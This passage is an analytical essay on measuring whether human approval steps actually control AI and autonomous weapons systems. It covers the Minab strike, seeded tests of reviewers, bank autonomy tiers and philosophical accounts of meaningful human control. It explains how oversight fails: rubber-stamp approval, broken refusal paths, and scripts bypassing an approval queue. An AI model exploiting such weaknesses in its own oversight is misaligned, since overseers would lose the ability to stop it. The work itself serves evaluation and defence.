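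On that first day, a strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 150 people, including 123 children, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026). Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to operate in this war. It cites news reports that a preliminary military inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target records. The site had once been part of a naval base. An American analyst noted in 2019 that it had changed, but the note never reached the main targeting database.

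Accounts of AI's part in the mistake have changed over time, and nearly all come from anonymous sources. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error and unlikely to be new technology. In July, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", staff had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were built into the software used to develop targets.

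In September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's internal investigators had listed excessive trust in AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and satellite images. The Chinese broadcaster CCTV, summarising American reports, added that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

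Officials have disclosed much less. According to *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said humans had approved the strike. The government had not formally released the investigation's findings by July, according to the Associated Press (2026), and in September it had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

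If the September reports are right, some staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning to mean that the record was current. In the July account, people dismissed warnings to save time, which sounds more like pressure for output. Both could have happened, in different offices or at different stages. Neither account shows that an AI system chose the school.

The target didn't require a hurried decision. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, a building can't move, and the record had been wrong for years. Anyone with the authority to refuse the strike could have prevented it before launch. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that reviewers who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it, so limited access probably mattered too.

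Central Command has since tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These changes may catch outdated records, but staff could also come to rely on the new checks as some reportedly relied on Maven.

### When approving almost everything is reasonable

Near-universal approval may be the right response to a reliable system. Even a careful reviewer approves almost everything when bad requests are rare, and it may be sensible not to check at all, as in the cheese factory. Checking a request is worth the cost only if:

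p × h × L > c

Here p is the chance that the request is bad, h is the chance that checking catches a bad one, L is the loss if it goes ahead, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose an engineer's check takes 30 seconds, or 50 cents of her time. One command in 10,000 is bad, a bad command costs $1,000 to fix, and she would catch half of the bad ones. The check then saves 5 cents on average, so she should approve without looking. If a bad command would cost $100,000 to fix, the check saves $5 on average and is well worth making. Anthropic's experiment shows that its testers rarely looked closely, but not that ordinary users would be better off if they looked closely.

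This argument works best where someone has measured the system's error rate and the possible losses are limited. It is much weaker for a strike that could kill a hundred children. The error rate can also change without the reviewer noticing if the developer updates the system or an attacker learns to mislead it. The approval rate alone is therefore not enough evidence to tell justified trust from rubber-stamping.

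Even where the argument holds, it is an odd defence of permission requests, because if the best policy is to approve without looking, the request does little except attach someone's name to the machine's decision. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide those cases by itself and send the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. This works only if the AI is uncertain when it is likely to be wrong, and it may not be if it relies on an outdated record that looks as reliable as a current one.

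Supporters of this approach can accept that the person no longer controls each action. In their view, people exercise control by testing the system and deciding which cases it may handle alone. They also think that asking people to approve thousands of routine actions only takes attention away from the few that need it.

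## Indicators that a permission has lost its weight

Organisations often use the approval rate to judge whether their reviewers still influence a system. The rate is easy to measure but is very weak evidence of that influence. Suppose a system makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them bad. A perfect reviewer refuses exactly those 10. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 1% of requests at random also refuses 10 on average, so both approve about 99%.

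| Reviewer | Approval rate | Bad requests let through | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses 1% at random | 99% | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 10 | 0 |

The first two reviewers have the same approval rate, and someone who approves everything has a rate only one point higher.

People also draw opposite conclusions from a high approval rate. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites a practitioner's proposal to give an agent more autonomy once people approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, and notes that nobody measured whether 95% is the right figure. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, treated routine agreement as a warning sign. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), if reviewers routinely agree with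 an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. The code reviewers Yu and colleagues studied may have approved more over time because they read less carefully or because the code got better.

### What to record

The indicators below are more informative, but each has at least one innocent explanation.

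| Indicator | What to record | What a bad reading may reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late answers | Share of answers that arrive after the point of no return | Too little time, or too many requests | Reviewers left trivial requests until later because the default action was fine |
| Time ratio | Time available divided by time required, for each request | Too little time | Reviewers worked slowly because nothing was urgent |
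| Effective refusals | Share of timely refusals that stopped the action | A broken control, a lack of authority, or tight coupling | A senior officer had good reason to overrule the refusal |
| Actions on default | Share of requests that the system settled without an answer | Too little time, a lost link, or inattention | The reviewer read the request and chose to let a veto window expire |
| Link availability | Share of requests during which the link worked throughout | Limited access | The mission plan called for radio silence |
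| Stopping overrun | Number of actions begun between a stop command and the actual stop | Tight coupling | The system was putting itself into a safe state |
| Refusals and edits | Share of requests that reviewers refuse or change | Deference, or too little information | The system rarely makes a bad request |
| Review time and difficulty | Whether reviewers spend longer on harder requests | Habit, hurry or deference | Experts recognise the hard cases quickly |
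| Catch rate | Share of seeded bad requests that reviewers refuse | Deference, or too little information | The seeded requests were ambiguous, and approving them was reasonable |

Several indicators together can rule out some innocent explanations. If a system settles most requests by default, the reviewers may have read them and had no objection, or may never have seen them. A log of when someone opened each request and whether the link was working can usually distinguish the two.

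If the time required is a median, a time ratio of 1 means that about half of all answers will be late. The panel that studied fires at nuclear plants wanted a ratio of at least 2. It is better to calculate the ratio for each request and report how many fall below 1, because a high average can hide urgent requests that nobody could have answered in time.

Logs often contain too few refusals to show whether refusing works. If reviewers refuse three requests a year and the system stops all three, that is weak evidence that it will stop a fourth. Jarmak recommends testing a gate in a contained environment by removing its dependencies one at a time. Testers then try approvals, refusals, timeouts, expired approvals and other routes to the same effect. A refused action has to fail by every route. Her own approval queue failed such an audit because missing dependencies let scripts bypass the step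 where they should have waited for a person. Another of her safeguards stopped working whenever a program it needed wasn't installed.

Whether reviewers slow down for difficult requests is a more useful indicator than speed alone, because fast review isn't necessarily careless, as Jarmak points out. Someone other than the reviewer has to rate the difficulty beforehand. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on both a one-line change and a change to the whole payment system, the difficulty of the request probably isn't affecting how much they read.

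Visible effort and reported confidence are also poor evidence of scrutiny. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code, and tracked their gaze, pulse, clicks and typing. When a fault made the automatic checks fail, participants readily found it. When the faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault while feeling highly confident. Some had run generic checks that couldn't have revealed it, and others saw evidence of the fault but misread it.

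### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the organisation places a known bad request among the real ones, blocks its effect, and records whether the reviewer refuses it. The share of these requests that the reviewer refuses is an estimate of h in the formula W = t × o × (h − f), where W is the permission's causal weight.

A reviewer who catches a share h of bad requests will miss all of n seeded ones with probability (1 − h)^n. If that probability is below 5%, a run of n misses is good evidence that the true catch rate is lower than h. The highest catch rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is therefore:

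h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Seeded bad requests, none refused | Catch rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who refuses all 30 probably has a catch rate above 90.5%. Results in between give less precise estimates. If the reviewer refuses 15 of 30, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 31% to 69%.

Planting 30 requests that should be refused would easily distinguish the two reviewers with a 99% approval rate. The perfect reviewer would refuse all 30, while the one who decides at random would have a 74% chance of refusing none.

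The catch rate isn't enough by itself, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every bad request. The organisation also needs to measure f, the share of good requests the reviewer refuses. When bad requests are rare, the refusal rate for ordinary requests is a fair estimate of f, but seeding some known good requests is more reliable.

Pooling reviewers' results can mislead. If half the reviewers catch every seeded request and the others catch none, the team's catch rate is 50%, but no individual reviewer's is. But testing each person 30 times can distort the work. If a reviewer normally sees 10 bad requests a month, adding 30 in one month quadruples the number, and she may become more alert. Spreading the 30 over a year increases the number of bad requests by only a quarter.

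The seeded requests also have to resemble the real bad ones. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people notice visible failures much more readily than silent ones, so a test made up of obvious blunders would overestimate the catch rate. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was a seeded test large enough to give a precise catch rate, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. But the commands were clearly dangerous, so the same people would probably have caught fewer subtle ones.

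Some systems are too dangerous to test with seeded requests during live use. If the block that stops a seeded request from taking effect failed on a live Patriot console, a false missile track could lead to a real launch. Air-defence crews would have to take the test on a simulator, or on a battery with no missiles loaded.

### Removing or randomising the gate

A seeded test measures the reviewer's judgement but doesn't show how much difference the whole arrangement makes. A stronger test runs the same simulated requests with the gate, without it, and with the reviewer's answers shuffled at random. Shuffling keeps the number of refusals the same but makes them unrelated to the merits of each request.

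Suppose a simulation contains 1,000 requests, 100 of them bad. The reviewer refuses 50 of the bad ones and 45 of the 900 good ones, and every refusal takes effect.

| Arrangement | Bad requests that go ahead | Good requests that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | 900 |
| Reviewer's answers, shuffled | 90.5 | 814.5 |
| Reviewer's real answers | 50 | 855 |

The gate stops 50 bad requests. The same number of refusals made at random would have stopped 9.5 of them on average, so the other 40.5 are due to the reviewer's judgement. With the real answers, 95% of good requests and 50% of bad ones go ahead, so W is 0.45. If the reviewer had decided by coin toss, shuffling the answers would have made no difference on average. If the refusals had had no effect, or if the reviewer had approved everything, all three rows would have been the same.

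This test compares final outcomes, so nobody has to estimate t, o, h and f separately or assume that they are independent. It can also reveal tight coupling if testers count all the damage by the end of the exercise, because the total then includes actions taken without a request for permission and cases where the system was refused but reached the same result another way.

Testers have to remove the permission step in simulation, because removing a working one from a live system would allow real harm. *ReplayRCA* (2026) has a similar design for software agents in a simulated back office. Before each irreversible action, an overseer sees the agent's task and its steps so far, then allows the action or replaces it with another. The overseer can intervene only once per run. It is penalized for intervening when the agent would have succeeded and for allowing a mistake, so neither always approving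 nor always refusing is a good strategy. The overseer is an AI model, so its results can't be used to estimate how well people would do, but the same set-up could work with human reviewers.

Testing people this way is harder, partly because a person who reviews the same request twice may remember it. Testers could record each answer once and replay it under all three arrangements, but only if a refusal doesn't affect later requests. In an air-defence exercise, refusing to shoot changes what follows, so testers would need separate crews to play the whole scenario under each arrangement. They would also need to repeat the runs, because both AI systems and crews vary between runs.

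### What banks might have to show

The most detailed proposal for measuring human approval comes from finance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, describes a document that would state what a bank's AI agent may do and give the evidence that it stays within those limits. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator.

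One framework sorts agents into tiers by autonomy. At tier T2, an agent carries out a task with several steps, and a person approves every material action. At T3, it handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. An agent counts as T2 only if its approval log shows people taking time over their decisions and sometimes editing or refusing what the agent proposes. If the log shows consistently reflexive acceptance, the agent counts as T3, even if the software is configured to require approval.

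The evidence for T2 includes:

- how long people take to approve;
- how often they edit and refuse;
- whether the request showed which resource the action would affect, and the consequence;
- the quality of a sample of reviews;
- how often people catch incorrect proposals that testers have inserted and will block.

At T3 the bank would instead measure the handover, including how long the person takes to acknowledge a request for help and how much longer they take to gain competent control.

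Careful reviewers of a very good agent would also seem to approve by reflex. The seeded test is therefore the most important item on the list, because only it directly measures how reviewers respond to a bad proposal.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the thresholds in practice. They also leave open whether tests of complacency predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. Reclassifying an agent as T3 need not make it more dangerous, because the label would then describe how people actually supervise it, and the bank could add safeguards that don't depend on approval.

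Other proposals are broader. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, their mental workload, and whether the system recovers. The ICO's *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK data protection regulator, expects organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reason, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also suggests, as an option, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

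### Measuring control in military research

Military researchers have mostly measured other things, such as whether people feel in control. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, did some of this work for the Dutch defence ministry. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes how eight soldiers worked with a simulated robot dog in virtual reality. The soldiers walked on a treadmill as they carried out a mission to find victims after an explosion in a block of flats.

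Several soldiers said that meaningful human control mattered but shouldn't increase their workload by making them approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. These findings are useful to designers and fit what is known about volume and access, but the trial didn't measure whether a soldier's decision changed what the robot did.

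In a later TNO experiment, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people without medical training to play a doctor during a pandemic. They had to assign 16 fictional patients to three intensive-care beds, six ward beds or treatment at home. Each participant did this first alone and then, in random order, with three kinds of AI support: the AI gave advice, handled some of the patients, or handled all of them after receiving instructions.

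The researchers measured three aspects of control. For subjective control, they asked participants how much control they felt and how content they were with the decisions. For normative control, a medical expert judged which decisions followed the ethical guidelines. For moral control, the researchers checked whether the decisions matched values the participant had stated earlier, such as whether younger patients should get priority.

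| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Subjective | No statistically significant difference between the arrangements |
| Normative | 54% of decisions followed the guidelines overall; compliance was highest when the person and the AI divided the patients |
| Moral | Decisions had no measurable connection to the stated values |

Participants' ratings of their own control didn't differ significantly even when the AI made every decision. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the result is a reason not to use questionnaires to establish that someone has control. Van den Bosch and colleagues think their way of asking about moral values was probably unsuitable.

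Compliance with guidelines is also only indirect evidence of control, as the researchers recognise, because an AI might follow the guidelines without any help from the person. In something close to a gate-removal test, the experiment found higher compliance when participants decided with the AI's advice than when the AI decided alone. But the AI followed the participant's stated values in only one of these arrangements, so the difference may not be due entirely to the person's decisions.

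Other researchers have suggested measures without testing them on a working team. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, a focus group of five experts proposed measuring people's performance and their awareness of the situation. *Team Metrics* (2024), written for a NATO research meeting, calls for measures of teamwork and readiness when several people control several drones. A crew could score well on all of these and still be unable to stop an attack in time.

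### Where to set the threshold

W falls on a scale, so someone has to decide how low it can go before a permission no longer counts as control. That cut-off may need to depend on the task, because a W of 0.3 might be acceptable for deleting temporary files but far too low for launching missiles. A fixed cut-off for every system, such as 0.1, would be simple to apply and would make systems easy to compare, but it would ignore this difference. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, argue that meaningful human control isn't binary and can vary between operational settings. Jarmak similarly advises against borrowing a pass rate from another system.

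The threshold could instead depend on the possible harm. Suppose a system with a veto window makes n bad requests a year, each causing a loss L if it goes ahead, and the organisation can tolerate an annual loss of A. The share of bad requests that the reviewer has to stop is at least:

1 − A / (n × L)

Suppose a company gets 10 bad requests a year and can tolerate a yearly loss of $5,000. The reviewer has to stop 50% of them if each would cost $1,000, and 99.5% if each would cost $100,000. When reviewers refuse few good requests, this required share is almost the same as W, so it can serve as the minimum W. No realistic reviewer will stop 99.5% of bad requests, so in the second case the company needs other safeguards, such as backups or tighter limits on what the system may do.

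This method requires a figure for tolerable harm, and setting one is a moral and political choice when people could be harmed. It also treats all bad requests as equally serious. Jarmak cites a study of pathologists in which time pressure made automation-bias errors more severe but no more frequent. A catch rate wouldn't reflect that change, so organisations should report results separately for the most serious requests.

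Another approach is to void the permission if any one factor is near zero. If every answer arrives in time and every refusal works, but the reviewer barely distinguishes good requests from bad ones, the three factors might be 1, 1 and 0.02. Their average is 0.67, but W is 0.02. Some assessment schemes use a similar principle. In *AgentStripes* (2026), which rates the maturity of AI agents, a missing approval step can limit an agent's overall rating. Hsu and colleagues set "floors", pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere can't offset.

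This rule can fail because several mediocre factors can lower W as much as one very low factor. If half the answers arrive in time, half the refusals work, and h − f is 0.5, W is only 0.125, even though no factor is near zero.

The three approaches fit together. An organisation can set a minimum W before testing, according to the harm at stake, and apply this definition:

- The permission has lost its weight if the tests show, with 95% confidence, that W is below the minimum.
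- The permission has enough weight if the tests show, with the same confidence, that W is above the minimum.
- Otherwise, its weight is unknown.

The one-factor rule reduces how much a company has to measure, because W can't be higher than any of its factors. If the company sets the minimum W at 0.5 and a reviewer refuses none of 30 seeded bad requests, h is probably below 0.095, and so is W. The company can then conclude that the permission has failed without measuring anything else. Showing that a permission works takes more measurement, because W can be below 0.5 even when every factor is above it.

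The weight of a permission will often be unknown, and the definition doesn't settle what to do then. Jarmak draws on a comparison of 41 government oversight policies. Its author found that people generally couldn't perform the functions the policies assigned to them, and argued that the institution deploying the system should have to show that human oversight works. This seems right for dangerous actions, because the institution chose the system, holds the logs, and can run the tests. Until it has shown that oversight works, nobody should count the permission as a safeguard.

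### Gradual decline and sudden failure

Indicators of attention, such as refusals, edits, review times and catch rates, usually change slowly because reviewers get used to a system over weeks or months. A monthly chart for each reviewer can reveal this change, although a single month may contain too few seeded tests to show it.

Indicators of access can drop to zero in a moment, such as when jamming cuts a link, a software update breaks the stop button, or an administrator removes someone's permission to refuse. Averages hide these failures, because a link that works 99% of the time could be down for 36 seconds every hour or for seven hours in a row once a month. If an enemy jams the link only during attacks, it could have 99% availability and never work when someone needs it.

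Timing can look stable and then deteriorate quickly. Suppose reviewers take 30 seconds on average to answer, and their times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. With a 36-second window, about 2% of answers are late. If a faster version of the system shortens the window to 24 seconds, about 98% are late, even though the ratio of the window to the average answer time has fallen only from 1.2 to 0.8. Queues cause a similar jump in late answers when the number of requests approaches what a reviewer can handle.

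The amount a system does after being told to stop can also rise suddenly once each action triggers more than one other on average. Organisations should therefore test links, stop controls and response times after every significant change to a system, and again under the heaviest load they expect. A yearly audit could find a reviewer who has gradually stopped reading requests, but it might come months after an update disabled the refusal button.

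### What limits these measurements

Armed forces have good reason to hide some of this information. An enemy who knew that a crew needs 40 seconds for each decision could plan an attack that leaves them 30. Governments could publish their test methods and let inspectors with security clearance see the results. Hsu and colleagues suggest a technique for confidential bank data that might help here. The organisation records a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint, when it collects the data, and inspectors can later check that nobody has altered the data. This would expose tampering after that point but not a log that was false from the start. Any legal duty to keep records would face the same problem.

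The requests that matter most may almost never occur. An air-defence crew might serve for years without seeing a friendly aircraft that looks like a missile. Simulation can supply more cases, but to show with 95% confidence that a reviewer catches at least 99.5% of bad requests, testers would need the reviewer to catch about 600 in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of bad request that the testers had thought of.

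**Awareness of testing.** People may be more careful when they know they are being tested. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of people supervising an AI agent on websites, didn't tell participants that it was about manipulative designs, so that they would behave naturally. An employer can't keep regular tests secret for long, but it can announce that they happen without revealing when. Poor results are then more informative than good ones, because reviewers who miss bad requests when they expect a test will probably miss them at other times too, while good results may only reflect the extra care.

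Frequent testing can also do harm. If most of the bad requests reviewers see are tests, they may assume the next one is too, and that approving it will have no consequences. They need to know to treat every request as real.

Reviewers can meet a target for almost any of these indicators without reviewing requests properly. If a manager requires them to refuse at least 1% of requests, a reviewer can meet the target by refusing 1% at random. A minimum review time leads people to leave the window open while they do something else, and a target for edits leads them to change punctuation. Jarmak warns that reviewers who have to justify each approval in writing may learn to enter meaningless text.

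Seeded tests are harder to cheat, but reviewers can learn to recognise the seeded requests and tell each other about them. Testers should keep changing the requests and, where possible, base them on recent real mistakes. They also have to decide who sees the results. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against using the tests to punish people. A reviewer who misses most of the seeded requests may have only 20 seconds for each request and no access to the original data, and replacing her would fix neither problem.

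## Does meaningful human control need a permission that can change the outcome?

If tests show that a permission has almost no causal weight, it seems natural to conclude that nobody really controls the system. But that depends on what control requires, and philosophers, lawyers and soldiers disagree about this. The argument for the conclusion has three premises:

1. A system is under meaningful human control only if a person's judgement about a particular action can change whether it happens.
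2. Once a permission has lost its weight, the person's answer can't change whether the action happens.
3. No decision that someone made earlier makes up for this.

If all three are true, a system whose permission has lost its weight is not under meaningful human control.

The third premise is too strong. A drone pilot who locks onto a car and then loses the link can't call off the attack, but he chose that car, and his choice seems to make up for the lost link. Defenders of the argument need the narrower premise that a decision about a *kind* of action, such as attacking any tank in a certain valley, doesn't make up for losing the power to stop a particular action.

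### Why each action might need its own judgement

The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro hold that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). One reason is that an attack's lawfulness depends on facts that can change at the last minute. Another is that software makes mistakes a person would notice at once. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite tests designed to fool image-recognition systems, which mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles.

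They want people to play three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", a person prevents mistakes that the machine doesn't recognise. As an "accountability attractor", a person can answer in court for a war crime. As a "moral agency enactor", a person rather than a machine makes the decisions that affect people's lives. A fail-safe actor clearly needs a refusal that works. It is much less clear that the other two roles need one, so how people judge the argument will depend on which role they care about most.

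### Control as responding to human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the idea that someone must be able to change each action as it happens. They start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors when a neighbour needs help fails the first part, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Applying this to people and machines together gives two conditions:

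- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who helps to design or use the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

A program trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs failed to track the right facts. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so the program relied on the snow to identify wolves. It gave correct answers, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

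A system can meet these conditions without anyone approving its actions. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that meaningful human control depends mainly on how far the system's behaviour varies with people's reasons, and less on a causal link between operator and machine. These reasons can be a designer's or a legislator's. People can also improve this tracking of reasons by changing the system's surroundings. For example, a self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists may be under meaningful human control on a road that keeps cyclists away from it.

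A permission could therefore have no effect on the outcome, perhaps because the "refuse" button is broken, and the system could still track human reasons perfectly if it only proposed good actions.

In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that robots attacking without supervision on a chaotic battlefield would be outside meaningful human control, because the robots couldn't reliably tell civilians from fighters. Tracing can also fail when knowledge and responsibility fall to different people. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do.

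Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that tracking is too demanding a requirement. In his example, a thermostat keeps his office at the temperature he chose. It can't take into account that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and needs a warmer room, but he still controls it. If the colleague falls ill, Wood is at fault for forgetting this need.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a different problem, which is that reasons often don't favour one option. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, even though the two aren't exactly equal. A system facing such a choice can respond to every relevant reason and still have to pick. This seems a good argument for keeping some permissions. A rescue robot might have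 equally defensible reasons to search a school or a hospital first, and people could reasonably want to make that choice themselves.

### An operator who would have been overridden

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to do something and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him do it by threatening him, hypnotizing him or manipulating his brain directly. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones had no alternative, but Frankfurt considers him just as responsible as if Black hadn't been there.

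Suppose an air-defence operator studies a track, correctly concludes that it is a missile and approves the launch. Without her knowledge, someone has set the battery to fire even if she refuses, so her decision cannot change the outcome. By Frankfurt's reasoning, she is still responsible for approving the launch because the override played no part in her decision.

Whether the battery meets the tracking condition depends on how the override works. If the override makes the battery fire at everything the operator refuses to engage, the battery would also fire at an airliner, and it fails the condition. If the override makes it fire only when the computer has reliably established that the object is a missile, the battery may pass. The operator can't satisfy the tracing condition, because she wrongly believes that she can stop the launch. Whoever set the override could satisfy it, if that person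 understands the battery and accepts responsibility for it. That person, rather than the operator, could then have meaningful human control of the battery.

The operator has a stronger claim to control under Fischer and Ravizza's original theory, because only the process that actually led to the action matters, and that process was her own careful judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their conditions to the whole system of people and machines, so an override that was never triggered arguably still matters.

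Philosophers have disputed Frankfurt's example for decades. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the objection that Jones keeps a small alternative, because he could have given the sign that makes Black step in. Frankfurt answers that giving such a sign isn't a morally significant action. In *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, Alvarez argues that the example is incoherent, because nothing could cause a person to perform an action they can't avoid.

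Neither objection affects the operator's case much, because the override only fires the missile and doesn't make her do anything. She is free to refuse, and if she did, she would have a good claim not to be responsible for the launch.

Her case does show that a person can be responsible without having control, which *Responsibility and Control* (1982) also concludes from Frankfurt's examples. An inquiry could fairly praise or blame her for approving. But if the object had been an airliner, she couldn't have saved it. If a person is there to prevent mistakes, their judgement must be able to change the action, as the premise says.

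### Graded control

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre took a position between these in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They asked that people make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, with enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and that the weapon be properly tested and its operators trained. Pressing a button "in a reflex when a light goes on" wouldn't be enough. But one informed decision can cover several targets, so a weapon could meet these conditions without asking permission for each target.

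Amoroso and Tamburrini make the required level of human control depend on the weapon, its target and its surroundings. They adapt five levels of control from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the person does | When it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that a program suggests | By default |
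| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | If states agree on an exception, such as for targets people chose during planning, or in areas without civilians |
| 4 | Can veto an attack that a program has started | If states agree on an exception, and only for defence against objects |
| 5 | Nothing after activation | Not acceptable, unless limits on time and area are so tight that people can trace each targeting decision to a human |

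A consent gate is level 3 and a veto window is level 4, so states would have to agree on an exception before using either. The default is stricter than a permission request because it requires a person to choose the target.

A version of the British Brimstone missile could search for targets by itself inside an area that an operator had marked. The operator had to believe there were valid targets there, but the missile picked which to hit. The rules of engagement for Afghanistan didn't allow this, so the Royal Air Force had the missiles modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

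The levels describe a person's formal role, which may differ from their influence. A reviewer who approves everything would rank at level 3, above an attentive supervisor with a working veto at level 4. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognise this problem. They warn that faster weapons could leave only an "illusion" of control, and they want operators to receive an understandable explanation of why the machine proposes a target. Requiring the human's decision to have a minimum causal weight at levels 3 and 4 would make their scheme harder to satisfy with a formal role alone.

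### Could designers restore the permission's weight?

In many systems, the person's answer can change the outcome, at least some of the time. A causal weight of 0.1 is low, but a reviewer with that weight who refuses few good requests would still stop about 10 of every 100 bad ones.

Designers can also give a permission more influence over the outcome. They decide how long a system waits, how much it does after one approval and what the reviewer sees. On this view, a permission that can no longer change the outcome is a fault to repair, and it doesn't show that permission requests are a poor way to control machines.

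Military competition makes the repair harder. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, notes that defence companies now advocate "kill chain acceleration", or speeding up military action past the limits of human thought. Suppose two rival navies each decide whether their weapons should wait for human permission. The table ranks the results for one navy from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | Rival's weapons wait | Rival's weapons don't wait |
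|---|---|---|
| Own weapons wait | 3 | 1 |
| Own weapons don't wait | 4 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, this navy does better if its own weapons don't wait. If the rival ranks the results the same way, neither waits and both get their third-best result, although each would prefer that both waited. They could agree to wait, but compliance is hard to check because a software update can remove the pause overnight.

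This depends on how much speed is worth. If being the only side with automatic weapons brought a serious risk of accidental war, a navy might prefer that both sides wait. Each navy would then be willing to wait as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

Competition gives a navy a reason, perhaps a good one, to give up some control, but it isn't evidence that the navy still has that control. Defenders of fast weapons therefore need to show that people can control them in some other way, and they usually answer that people do so beforehand.

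### Deciding in advance

Devitt proposes that commanders prepare an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later can't decide for themselves. Careful reasoning about an attack takes time, so people would do it before the operation, working with the system during its development, training and exercises. A simulation would slow down a fast system, such as a cyber defence, so that they could work through each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol. They would then authorise certain actions and accept responsibility for them. Devitt proposes only the method, and each directive would need its own legal and operational limits.

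The medical comparison is imperfect because patients accept risks for themselves, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk. A doctor may also notice that a patient's directive doesn't fit the situation, whereas a weapon will follow its directive unless someone has programmed it to detect such a mismatch.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. In *Meaningful Human Command*, a separate work with the same main title, they prefer the model of mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. The commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve the goal. But mission command depends on trust and shared understanding. A lieutenant can realise that an order no longer serves its purpose, or refuse one that has become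 unlawful. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

Wood goes further and defends weapons that nobody can stop after launch. He distinguishes the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that people need to be in only the policy loop. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. People could still control it by keeping it away from building sites, or by using it near farms only at night. They could limit its range and flight time, or require several sensors to agree before it attacks. Wood calls a weapon used this way "will-extending", because it carries out what a person has already decided.

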